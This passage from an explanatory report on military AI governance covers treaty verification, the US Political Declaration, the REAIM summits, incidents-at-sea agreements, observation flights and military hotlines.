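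Wan and colleagues compared 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires adversaries to trust each other somewhat and both feel vulnerable, and that agreements without enforcement cannot slow a collapse of trust. The laser ban is a counterexample to the claim about enforcement. The study's data cover how often treaties include checks but not how often states comply.

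Arms control also works better when the limit is clear. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) puts clear lines first among the conditions for success and notes that states enforce arms control mainly by reciprocity, since no higher authority can punish a violator. Reciprocity works only if each side can tell when the other has broken the limit. If an autonomous attack looks exactly like a remotely controlled one, the victim has no definite violation to respond to.

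### Declarations, summits, incident agreements and hotlines

Some governments have settled for promises that need no verification. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse this non-binding declaration promise legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a law journal article, links the growing urgency of such rules to the use of uncrewed vehicles in Ukraine. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* lists 54 endorsing states and three working groups, one led by Canada, that study how to put the declaration into practice.

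The declaration has given allies a common checklist, which could help countries that had no rules of their own. For the United States it mostly repeats Directive 3000.09. China and Russia have not endorsed it, and no government is known to have cancelled or changed a weapon because of it. The first version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised text of November 2023 left that out. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar joint statement a year later, which remains the clearest shared limit on military AI between the two countries.

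The declaration appeared during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in The Hague, where China joined the United States and about 60 other states in a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries supported a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits have brought officers, companies and diplomats together, but support has fallen as the texts have become more specific.

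Rules for encounters have a better record. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union barred ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on each other and required the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. The Cold War continued for almost two decades without a fatal clash growing into a war at sea, though no one can say how much of that was due to the agreement. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems, which might set safe distances and require a way for each side to tell that a machine is uncrewed. No governments have adopted one. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a ban, because a ship's crew can see how close a drone comes whatever software it runs.

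*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop report, points to observation flights as another way to reassure rivals. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly over each other's territory with cameras, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Such flights could reveal uncrewed jets parked at a new airfield, but not aircraft stored inside a shed.

A hotline works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. In May 2025, after days of drone and missile attacks between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Two swarms could exchange fire many times before anyone picked up a phone, so a hotline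 is useful for stopping the retaliation afterwards, when people are again making the decisions.
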